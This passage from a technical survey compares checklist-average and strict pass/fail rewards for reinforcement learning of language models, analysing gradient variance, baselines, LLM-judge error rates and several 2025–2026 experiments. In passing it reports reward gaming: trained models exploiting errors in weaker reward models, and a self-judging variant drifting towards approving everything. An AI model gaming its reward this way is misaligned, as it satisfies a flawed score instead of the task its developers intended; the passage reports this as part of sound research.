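The comparison also assumes that nothing rescales the rewards afterwards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) averages many people's 0/1 votes into a fractional reward. It points out that dividing by a group's tiny standard deviation can give one vote out of 40 as much weight as a unanimous vote.

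### Strict success is a different objective

Most pass/fail rewards for checklist tasks aren't coin flips. The bakery's Page B passes four of its five checks, so a coin with probability 0.8 would accept it 80% of the time, but strict success always rejects it. Strict success usually has a lower mean than the checklist average, and the coin-flip result does not apply to it.

The following table compares the two rewards for five independent checks, ignoring judge errors. Each check passes 80% of the time in one case and 30% in the other.

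| | Average, 80% each | Strict success, 80% each | Average, 30% each | Strict success, 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.0024 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.032 | 0.220 | 0.042 | 0.0024 |
| Chance that a group of eight contains different rewards | 99.9% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | 1.9% |

With five independent checks that each pass 80% of the time, strict success has almost seven times the variance of the average. At a 30% pass rate, the average has about seventeen times the variance of strict success. The two variances are equal at a pass rate of about 55%. Correlation between the checks makes the two rewards more similar, and they are identical if all five checks always pass or fail together.

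The two rewards can also push the model in different directions. Suppose the model has a separate parameter for each of five checks, and one check passes 10% of the time while the other four pass 50% of the time. The gradient of strict success is proportional to 1 − p for each check, where p is the check's pass rate, so it pushes the hard check 1.8 times as strongly as each of the others. The gradient of the average is proportional to p(1 − p), so it pushes the hard check 0.36 times as strongly. Following even a precise estimate of the average's gradient can therefore be a poor way to raise strict success.

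### The chance that a group contains any difference

A reward with a variance of 0.0024 may look steady, but it is nearly constant because almost every answer gets 0. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures is largest at a pass rate of p = 0.5, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is close to Gp when p is small. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups contain both for pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, which corresponds to groups of eight. For groups of that size, the chance falls to 57% at a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9.

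If each of the five checks passes 30% of the time, the probability p of strict success is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. The model needs about 410 answers on average to produce one that passes, and fewer than one in fifty groups of eight answers contains any difference in reward. With the checklist average, a group is uninformative only if all eight answers satisfy the same number of checks, which happens less than once in 2,000 groups. The average's higher variance is useful here because it comes from differences between answers that strict success scores the same.

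*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) bases its reward on this reasoning. The reward is meant to have non-zero variance whenever answers differ in quality, and it keeps partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

Strict success is less rare when the checks depend on a common ability. Suppose half the answers pass each check with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5. Each check still passes 30% of the time overall, but the correlation between checks is now 0.19. The chance that answers in a group receive different rewards under strict success rises from 1.9% to about 12%, because the better answers pass all five checks about 3% of the time. The checklist average still gives different rewards within nearly every group.

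Partial credit loses this advantage when almost every answer passes every check. If each of the five independent checks passes 99% of the time, each reward varies within only 33% of groups, because the other groups contain only perfect answers.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined 32,653 groups of answers from training with checklist rewards. In 24.5% of the groups, all answers received identical scores, almost always because every answer satisfied every criterion. In 75.4% of the groups, every answer scored at least 0.8.

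Calculations that assume independence also overstate how often rewards differ within real groups, because prompts vary in difficulty and answers to an easy prompt tend to pass together. Yazdani and colleagues scored groups of eight answers with checklist points and found equal rewards in 5.8% of pairs on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions. A tied pair does much less harm than a tied group. With five independent checks, each passed 80% of the time, 32% of pairs tie, but all eight answers tie in only about 0.1% of groups.

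### From reward variance to gradient variance

The average of s over a model's answers is zero, so the expected policy gradient E[Rs] is the covariance between the reward and the score function, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, emphasise. Only variation in the reward that goes together with variation in s can therefore contribute to the direction of learning. For a pass/fail reward, this covariance is

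p(1 − p) × (average s of accepted answers − average s of rejected answers)

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) has √(p(1 − p)) in place of p(1 − p), which is what remains after division by the reward's standard deviation.

With a fixed baseline b, the variance of the estimate from one answer is

E[(R − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖true gradient‖²

If b is the mean reward and (R − b)² is uncorrelated with ‖s‖², the first term equals Var(R) × E[‖s‖²]. This part of the gradient's variance is then proportional to the variance of the reward.

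Several papers rely on some version of this proportionality. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why training stalled on a mixture of tasks that were mostly too easy or too hard. The paper bounds the mean squared size of the update by p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G) times the average squared length of the scores. This bound averages the two factors separately, which treats them as unrelated. It also includes both signal and noise, so its peak at p = 0.5 does not by itself show that the signal is strongest there.

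*MMR1* (2025) goes further and claims that the gradient's variance lies between two fixed multiples of the reward's variance. The upper limit holds if the score vectors have bounded length, but the lower limit does not hold. In the example with answers worth 0.4 and 0.8, the lower limit implies a gradient variance of at least 0.01, but the variance is zero when the mean reward is the baseline.

Without a baseline, even a reward that never varies can give noisy gradient estimates. Suppose a one-parameter model writes the better of two answers 75% of the time, and both answers get a score of 0.75. The true gradient is zero, but without a baseline its estimate has a variance of 0.105. A pass/fail reward that accepts only the better answer has the same mean, and although the reward itself varies, its gradient estimate has a variance of only 0.012. Subtracting the mean reward lowers the variance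 of the gradient estimate to zero for the constant score and raises it to 0.047 for the pass/fail reward.

### Signal and noise in the five-check example

The same amount of noise matters less when the true gradient is larger, so comparing variances alone is not enough. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate from one sample. The inverse of this ratio is the number of answers over which the estimate must be averaged before the noise is no larger than the signal.

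The table applies this to the five independent checks, again with one parameter per check, and uses the mean reward as the baseline. The comparison is fair because all five checks are equally hard, so the gradients of both rewards point in the same direction.

| | Average, 80% each | Strict success, 80% each | Average, 30% each | Strict success, 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the true gradient | 0.0051 | 0.0215 | 0.0088 | 0.000014 |
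| Variance of the estimate from one answer | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.0059 |
| Answers needed for noise to equal signal | 6 | 4 | 5 | 409 |

When each check passes 30% of the time, the average has the noisier gradient but needs only about 1/86 as many answers as strict success. At 80%, the average has the less noisy gradient but needs more answers, because a small change to one parameter moves strict success about twice as much, which more than makes up for the extra noise. In this model, strict success needs fewer answers once each check passes more than about 71% of the time. The exact crossover means little because a real model shares its parameters between checks, but the example shows that lower gradient variance does not guarantee faster learning.

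### When accepted and rejected answers have scores of different lengths

When each check passes 80% of the time, strict success would have even lower variance with a baseline other than the mean reward. The squared score length is 0.20 for an accepted answer but averages 1.09 for rejected answers, because failing a check that usually passes is unlikely, and less likely outcomes have longer scores. With no baseline, rejected answers contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, and the variance is 0.044. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.33 makes them contribute, which doubles the variance to 0.087.

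The best fixed baseline is an average of the rewards weighted by ‖s‖²:

b* = E[R‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

The best baseline, b*, equals the mean reward only if the reward and ‖s‖² are uncorrelated. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows that any other baseline b adds E[‖s‖²](b − b*)² to the variance. For strict success at 80%, b* is 0.08, and using it lowers the variance to 0.039. With the best baseline for each reward, the number of answers needed drops from four to two for strict success and from six to four for the checklist average. The choice of baseline therefore matters about as much here as the choice of reward.

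Computing ‖s‖² for every answer takes a lot of computation, so practical methods use substitutes. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use answer length, assuming that each token adds a similar amount to ‖s‖². On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, their model solved 68.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68.0% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, it solved 50.0%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO. Their method also drops the division by the standard deviation, so these small differences are hard to attribute to the baseline.

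In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the squared score length, ‖s‖², from the model's token probabilities and give each token position its own baseline. They found that ‖s‖² differed widely between answers in the same group. With groups of four, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and avoided the surges in gradient size that preceded training collapse in the methods they compared. These results are better evidence that score length matters, but they don't isolate how much of the effect comes from its correlation with the reward.

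### Which claims hold at every pass rate

It is a theorem that a score between 0 and 1 never has higher variance than a pass/fail reward with the same mean. Another theorem shows that, under any fixed baseline, the gradient never gets less noisy when the score is replaced with a random reward that is 1 with probability equal to the score and 0 otherwise. Neither theorem implies that a checklist average has lower variance than strict success, or that the model learns faster from it. Those claims depend on the pass rate, the baseline and the correlation between checks.

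Published arguments for graded rewards can omit this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop revealing specified facts. Their pass/fail reward was 1 if an answer contained no forbidden term, and one of their graded rewards shrank exponentially with the number of forbidden terms. They argue that a pass/fail reward loses its variance when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1, while graded rewards keep theirs.

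This is plausible near 0, where the graded reward can separate an answer with one forbidden term from an answer with ten, but it is wrong near 1. If nearly every answer is clean, both rewards are nearly always 1, and by the Bhatia–Davis inequality the graded reward's variance must also approach zero. With the decay setting that worked best in their tests, an answer with one forbidden term scores 0.14 instead of 0. If the few remaining failures each contain one such term, the graded reward has about three quarters of the pass/fail reward's variance.

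In their experiments, the exponential reward finished slightly worse than pass/fail on all three measures of forgetting. A second graded reward, which penalised the most important terms more heavily, matched in 500 training steps what pass/fail achieved in 1,500. The final differences were small compared with the variation between the 20 subjects to be forgotten, but the contrast between the two graded rewards suggests that the choice of what to penalise mattered more than grading itself.

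## When does averaging a judge's verdicts outweigh the error of partial credit?

For an answer that meets every requirement, a checklist average is usually more accurate than a single verdict, because judges recognise one satisfied requirement more reliably than a fully satisfactory answer. For an answer that fails, the average is more accurate only if the answer earns little partial credit. Using error rates they measured for a 20-billion-parameter judge, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere calculated that a list of six checks beats a single verdict on a failing answer only if the answer satisfies no more than two of them. Their calculation probably underrates checklists, because it counts a judge's general leniency as an error, and GRPO removes a constant leniency when it subtracts the group mean.

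### Judge errors and the relaxation gap

Sensitivity is the probability that a judge accepts something that meets the standard, and specificity is the probability that it rejects something that doesn't. Write h and c for the sensitivity and specificity of one verdict on the whole answer, and h′ and c′ for those of a verdict on a single check. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and failing answers is

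α = h + c − 1

and α′ is the same quantity for a single check. Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that ignores the answer, and negative for a judge that prefers failures.

Let S be 1 if an answer truly satisfies every check and 0 if not. The relaxation gap Δ is the share of checks that the answer truly satisfies, minus S. The gap is 0 for a correct answer, and for a failing answer it is the partial credit a perfect judge would give. The bakery's Page B, which breaks only the word limit, has a gap of 0.8, and the curt Page C has one of 0.2.

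On average, the whole-answer verdict is

(1 − c) + αS

and the checklist reward is

(1 − c′) + α′(S + Δ)

Both formulas start with a constant, the rate at which the judge accepts failures. The checklist formula also contains the gap, which improving the judge cannot remove.

### The error on a single answer

Dash and colleagues take strict success, S, as the goal, so the ideal update is (S − b)s, where b is the baseline and s is the score function. An actual reward R gives the update (R − b)s. The baseline cancels when the two are subtracted, leaving a difference of (R − S)s. For a given answer, the update's mean squared error is therefore ‖s‖² times the average of (R − S)². Since ‖s‖² is the same for both rewards, their errors differ only through that average, which equals squared bias plus variance.

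A whole-answer verdict is either right or wrong by exactly 1, so its mean squared error is the chance of a wrong verdict, which is 1 − h for a correct answer and 1 − c for a failing one.

If the checklist's K verdicts are independent, the variance is at most 1/(4K), the bound given earlier. Positive correlations between the verdicts can raise the variance above this bound.

On a correct answer, the checklist's error is

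(1 − h′)² + h′(1 − h′)/K

which is never more than 1 − h′. So the checklist does at least as well as the whole-answer verdict whenever h′ ≥ h, even if the list is short. On a failing answer, it does at least as well if

(1 − c′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − c

These two conditions make up Theorem 1 of the Cohere paper. Adding checks shrinks only the 1/(4K) term. If the squared term alone exceeds 1 − c, the checklist has the larger error no matter how many checks it contains. The paper includes this result as a corollary.

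### What the measured error rates imply

To estimate these rates, Dash and colleagues had two judges assess answers from the model they were about to train, and compared the verdicts with IFEval's rule-based checks. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can test, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, whole answer (h) | 0.477 | 0.552 |
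| Sensitivity, one check (h′) | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| Specificity, whole answer (c) | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| Specificity, one check (c′) | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| α, whole answer | 0.139 | 0.261 |
| α′, one check | 0.590 | 0.572 |

Separate checks do better mostly because they have higher sensitivity. The smaller judge rejects more than half of the answers that satisfy every constraint, but when it checks each constraint separately, it rejects only one in eight of the satisfied ones.

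With six checks and the smaller judge, the formulas give the following errors. The variances are the exact values for independent verdicts.

| Checks satisfied | Average checklist reward | Squared bias | Variance | Checklist error | Whole-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.114 | 0.338 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.48 | 0.230 | 0.029 | 0.259 | 0.338 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.334 | 0.026 | 0.360 | 0.338 |
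| 5 of 6 | 0.77 | 0.600 | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.338 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.523 |

The checklist cuts the error on correct answers by a factor of about fifteen but nearly doubles it on near misses. The theorem's condition stops holding once a failing answer satisfies more than about 44% of six checks, and an unlimited number of checks raises this threshold only to about 51%. For the larger judge, the threshold is 37% with six checks and 44% with unlimited checks. These thresholds are lower because the larger judge is better at rejecting failing answers as a whole but no better at rejecting failed checks.

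The paper also reports that a stricter condition, under which the checklist has no more bias than the whole-answer verdict, holds for 81.5% of the sampled answers with either judge. On failing answers, the condition requires α′Δ ≤ c′ − c, which allows a gap of at most 9% for the smaller judge and less than 1% for the larger. An answer can satisfy one constraint and stay within 9% only if its prompt has at least eleven constraints. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of answers that satisfy every constraint or none, and the condition fails for nearly every answer that earns partial credit.

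### Errors that are shared or fixed

The 1/(4K) bound assumes independent errors. With six checks and a correlation of 0.3 between the errors on each pair, the variance bound rises from 0.042 to 0.104, and the smaller judge's threshold falls from 44% to 34%. Dash and colleagues have the judge assess each check in a separate call, which probably helps, as it did in Sunkavalli's essay grading.

Splitting a judgement into parts can improve accuracy much less than it would if the parts' errors were independent. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the question of whether a coding agent succeeded into three criteria, covering the task requirements, the output format and signs of failure in the logs. Each criterion alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and averaging their scores raised accuracy to 78.3%. A majority vote of three independent yes/no verdicts, each right 76% of the time, would be right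 about 85% of the time. The comparison is rough because the method averages graded scores instead of counting votes, but it suggests that the three criteria share many errors.

The theorem also treats each verdict as an independent random draw. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this assumption by having seven open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Even among answers with the same true label, GPT-OSS-20B's repeated verdicts on an answer had a correlation of 0.80, so ten verdicts carried as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. If the judge behaves similarly on checklists, most of what the theorem counts as variance is a repeatable mistake about a particular answer, and asking again would barely reduce it. Averaging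 over different checks could still reduce it, provided that a mistake on one check doesn't usually come with a mistake on another.

Error rates also differ between checks. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A single c′ can therefore look tolerable even when a few checks are nearly useless.

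### Leniency that the group mean removes

A more basic objection, which follows from the formulas and not from an experiment, is that GRPO's baseline removes the constant part of the error. Dash and colleagues subtract the same b from the ideal reward and the judge's reward, so b cancels and the constant 1 − c′ stays in the error. In GRPO, the baseline is the mean of the judge's own rewards. If a judge accepts 28% of failed checks on every answer, it raises all the rewards in the group by the same constant, and subtracting the group mean removes that constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, makes the same point about pass/fail rewards. After the subtraction, the remaining signal is the true reward multiplied by α.

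A useless judge can even have a lower mean squared error than a useful one. Suppose 10% of answers are correct. A judge that rejects everything is wrong about 10% of them, so its average squared error is 0.10, leaving aside differences in ‖s‖². A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.19. But the first judge gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it, while the second gives a strong signal.

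The multiplier α is also less harmful than its contribution to the bias suggests. It shortens the average update without changing its direction, and a larger learning rate can correct for that, although it increases the noise along with the signal. It is therefore fairer to compare the number of answers needed for noise to equal signal, as before. The table applies the measured error rates to the same example of five independent checks that each pass 80% of the time. It assumes independent errors and uses the mean reward as the baseline for the last two rows.

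| | Perfect judge | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, whole-answer verdict | 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Mean squared error, checklist average | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Answers needed, whole-answer verdict | 4 | 440 | 119 |
| Answers needed, checklist average | 6 | 19 | 20 |

The whole-answer verdict has the lower mean squared error in every column, but the checklist needs far fewer answers with either real judge because of the gap between α and α′. The smaller judge's whole-answer verdict keeps only 14% of the true difference between correct and failing answers, while its checks keep 59% of theirs. A correlation of 0.3 between errors would raise the number of answers the checklist needs from 19 to about 34, still far below the whole-answer verdict's 440. The example favors checklists in one respect, because all its checks are equally hard. If some checks were harder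 than others, partial credit would also change the direction of the update, and no baseline corrects that.

Subtracting the group mean removes an offset only if it is the same for every answer, so a bias towards confident writing remains. If the judge's error rates differ between checks, the average checklist reward is a constant plus the sum of α′ₖYₖ/K, where Yₖ is 1 if the answer truly satisfies check k and α′ₖ is the judge's α′ for that check. The subtraction removes the constant, but each α′ₖ still acts as an unintended weight, and a check that the judge cannot assess at all drops out of the reward.

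Putting α first has some experimental support. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that in a simplified model of group-normalised training, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of α. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial errors in its rewards. Accuracy rose when α was positive and fell when it was negative. However, equal values of α didn't give equal results. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that at α = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Specificity therefore deserves more attention than the cancellation alone would suggest.

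Another way to remove the offset is to have the judge compare answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward for that criterion is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. A lenient judge can't raise every answer's reward, because one answer's win is another's loss. In a fiction-writing test, a model trained this way beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on absolute rubric scores. The method also introduces the criteria gradually, so pairwise judging may explain only part of the difference.

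### Whether strict success is the right goal

The theorem's conclusions about near misses depend on treating their partial credit as an error. Whether it is an error depends on what the user needs, as with the bakery's word limit. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a list of book recommendations that leaves out the authors' names gets 0.8, which is too generous only if the list is useless without the names. If partial credit is the goal, the relaxation gap is no longer a bias, and only the judge's errors remain.

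Some developers want strict success. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, scores each requirement separately and gives a positive reward only if the answer satisfies all of them. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this option, although it uses the same verdicts as the checklist average. For six checks with the smaller judge's error rates and independent errors, a correct answer passes all six verdicts 44% of the time, and an answer that misses one requirement does so 14% of the time. The difference of 0.30 is more than twice the whole-answer verdict's α of 0.139. Most of the benefit on near misses comes from judging each requirement separately, which doesn't require partial credit. However, the judge rejects 56% of correct answers this way, slightly more than with a single verdict.

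Credit for a failing answer doesn't always mislead the model, even when the goal is strict success. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model with exact gradients and find that answers with rewards below the current average generally don't become more likely. The smaller judge gives an answer that satisfies five of six checks 0.77 on average. That credit pushes the model towards such answers while the mean reward is below 0.77, and away from them once the mean is higher.

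Partial credit causes trouble when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can then settle on partly correct answers for an arbitrarily long time. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two constraints each. When the model could already satisfy one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one if it got half a point for each, but learned both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, either reward tended to work. Starting probabilities don't fully determine which reward works, since in some unequal pairs the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, while the pass/fail reward failed.

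### Training with checklist rewards

The Cohere experiments started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with additional supervised training on mathematics and code. The training set had 56,339 prompts with constraints of the 25 types used in IFEval. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a fixed list of yes/no questions, usually five to eight. Training used GRPO for 500 steps with groups of eight answers, and the judge gave one verdict on each question. The learned rewards used neither the true constraints nor the rule-based checks. The final evaluation used IFEval's rules, so a model that had learned only to get passing verdicts from the judge would not score well. A variant in which the model judges its own answers drifts towards approving everything unless extra training terms prevent it.

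| Reward | IFEval score after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9 |
| Whole-answer verdict, 20B judge | 80.8 |
| Checklist average, 20B judge | 84.2 |
| Whole-answer verdict, 120B judge | 85.6 |
| Checklist average, 120B judge | 85.0 |
| Rule-based checks | 88.9 |

With the smaller judge, the checklist produced about two thirds as much improvement as rule-based checks did, and it beat the whole-answer verdict by 3.4 points, or about 18 of the 541 prompts. With the larger judge, it trailed the whole-answer verdict by 0.6 points, or about three prompts, which is too few to separate the methods. This fits the prediction that separate checks help most when whole-answer verdicts are poor.

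It doesn't fit the size of the measured errors. With a sensitivity of 0.552, the larger judge rejects nearly half of the answers that pass IFEval's rules, yet training on its verdicts works as well as training on the checklist. Dash and colleagues suggest that some of these rejections are reasonable. A judge may, for instance, reject a list of science fiction books because *1984* is really political fiction, while the rules cover only the number of items and the closing phrase. If so, h measures agreement with IFEval more than the judge's competence, and the 440 and 119 answers in the earlier table make whole-answer verdicts look worse than they are.

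The experiment also can't show that averaging caused the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 generated the checklists, so the checklist runs benefited from a strong model's interpretation of every prompt, which the whole-answer judge didn't have. The checklist runs also used several judge calls per answer instead of one. No run required every checklist verdict to be positive, so the effect of asking separate questions can't be separated from the effect of partial credit. Each score comes from the best run in a search over learning rates, which adds some uncertainty to the 3.4-point difference.

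Training and testing on the same 25 types of constraint may inflate the scores of all the methods. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduces IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new constraints, and finds that most models overfit the small set in earlier tests and generalise poorly to new ones. The Cohere model at least kept its other abilities. With the 120B judge and the checklist, its score on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark rose from 87.6 to 90.2, although the training prompts contained no mathematics.

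### Better checks or a better judge

Shorter runs of 200 steps varied the judge and the source of the checklist separately. The true constraints in the table are those recorded in the training data, which a developer would not normally have.

| Source of the checks | Starting model as judge | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
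| True constraints | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Rule-based checks reached 87.2 in the same number of steps. Good checklists brought no improvement when the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so splitting a task into simple questions doesn't help if the judge can't answer them.

Once the judge is adequate, improving the list matters more than improving the judge. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's checks with the true constraints gained 3.5 points with the 20B judge, while replacing the 20B judge with the 120B judge gained 1.6 points. The starting model's own checks were so poor that the 20B judge could barely use them. Dash and colleagues report that a generated list can leave out a constraint, merge two into one question, split one requirement into too many questions, or require something the user never wanted, such as an engaging style. Theorem 1 doesn't account for these faults because it assumes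 that the list defines success correctly.

With the true constraints as checks, training with the 20B judge came within 1.3 points of training with rule-based checks, even though the judge's measured specificity implies that it accepts 28% of failed constraints. The large offset in the reward therefore did little damage here, as expected from the argument about the group mean. However, the specificity was measured on the untrained model's answers and may have changed during training.

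## Can a reward have too little variance?

A reward can have too little variance if it lacks response contrast. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward barely separates the model's own answers, even if it ranks them all correctly. Lan and colleagues use this result to argue against checklist averages, because averaging checks lowers the variance. But part of the variance that averaging removes is judge noise, and losing that does no harm.

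### Why a flat reward slows training

Razin and colleagues study the variance of the reward across a model's answers to the same prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs they put in the right order. A perfectly accurate reward model can still produce very little variance, since rewards of 0.501 and 0.499 order a pair as well as 1 and 0 do.

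The expected policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score function s, so the reward's standard deviation limits its length:

‖E[Rs]‖ ≤ √Var(R) × √E[‖s‖²]

If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient, and small changes to the parameters hardly affect the expected reward. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly after a few steps, but Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink as well.

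Let V be the reward's variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Their theorem states that the time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

The factor C depends on the size of the increase, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum answer length and how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. The bound also holds for an increase in the true reward when training uses a different reward.

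Because of the cube root, the minimum time depends only weakly on V. Halving V raises the minimum time by 26%, and reducing V a thousandfold raises it tenfold. For five independent checks that each pass 30% of the time, the average has about 17 times the variance of strict success, so the minimum time is about 2.6 times as long for strict success. The earlier calculation for the same example gave a much larger difference, 409 answers against 5, because it included the noise from sampling answers, whereas the theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

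The theorem also gives only a lower bound on training time. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards within GRPO to raise their variance, and infers from the theorem that training will be faster. That doesn't follow, because lowering the minimum time need not lower the actual time. Razin and colleagues warn against multiplying all rewards by a constant, because this also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In their preliminary runs, the scaling didn't change the results.

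"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that, for a simplified model with a separate parameter for every answer, training can be arbitrarily slow even if the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training can be fast with a reward that misorders nearly every pair, provided that it scores one good answer far above the rest. The paper also proves that the best reward depends on the model being trained. A reward that separates only answers the model almost never writes has little variance for that model, though it may suit another.

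### Experiments with an accurate but flat reward

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserved every ranking but left almost no difference between the rewards for different responses to those prompts. With all the rewards on the same overall scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five and 0.26 for the true reward.

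Training on the flat reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall, as the language model exploited their errors.

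Across the six reward models, initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training after one epoch, and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward over the same period. The second correlation was weaker in three similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward better in all four experiments.

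High variance can also come from confident mistakes. In nine comparisons of publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance always produced the largest increase in its own score but never the largest increase in the true reward, because it was the least accurate on the language models' own answers.

### Averaging categories of checks

Lan and colleagues applied this reasoning to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written checklists whose checks fall into five categories. They used the earlier formula for weighted checks to prove that averaging reduces variance, assuming that the category scores have equal variances and that all their correlations stay below some limit ρ < 1.

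Qwen3-4B then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Qwen3-32B judged them. The table gives the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Reward | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average over all checks | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the correlation between categories. The five category variances average 0.182, so averaging leaves 0.10/0.182, or 55%, of the variance. With equal weights,

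ρ + (1 − ρ)/5 = 0.55

which gives ρ ≈ 0.44. The five categories are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is approximate because a typical HealthBench prompt has checks in only 3.4 of the five categories. Using 3.4 in place of 5 lowers the correlation to about 0.36.

To avoid the contraction, Lan and colleagues train on one category at a time and switch categories between epochs, a method they call ARL-RR. At all four model sizes, ARL-RR scored higher than training on the average.

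| Model | Average of all checks | One category at a time | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.6 | 57.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 78.8 | 2.6 |

The scores are averages over five runs, and the judge used in training also did the final grading. Alternating also roughly halved the time per training step, because the judge had fewer checks to process.

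### Can contraction explain the gains?

Contraction is a doubtful explanation because these runs used GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If the bakery pages' checklist rewards were ten times smaller, their GRPO advantages would be the same. Reducing the variance from 0.182 to 0.10 shrinks the standard deviation by about a quarter, but GRPO's division cancels any uniform shrinkage.

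Dividing by the standard deviation can't help a group whose rewards are all equal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures the share of prompts on which the reward varies. This share should usually be higher when the reward averages several categories than when it uses only one, because answers that tie in one category often differ in another. Razin and colleagues suggest a similar benefit from combining several reward models.

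Their own GRPO runs don't show that a larger variance helps after rescaling, either. Those runs used groups of two answers, and in a group of two GRPO turns any unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, however small the gap.

Some of the gain from alternating probably comes from the order of the categories. When Lan and colleagues searched for a good order, the 4B model's score rose from 71.2 with random orders to as much as 74.6, although every category still got three of the fifteen epochs. That is a larger gain than alternating produced, and contraction can't account for it. Alternating also changes the effective weights, because each category gets the same training time however many points its checks carry. Repeating the comparison without dividing by the standard deviation would help separate these explanations. The gains were similar with GSPO and DAPO, two relatives of GRPO, but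 both also divide by the standard deviation.

### Which kind of variance is missing?

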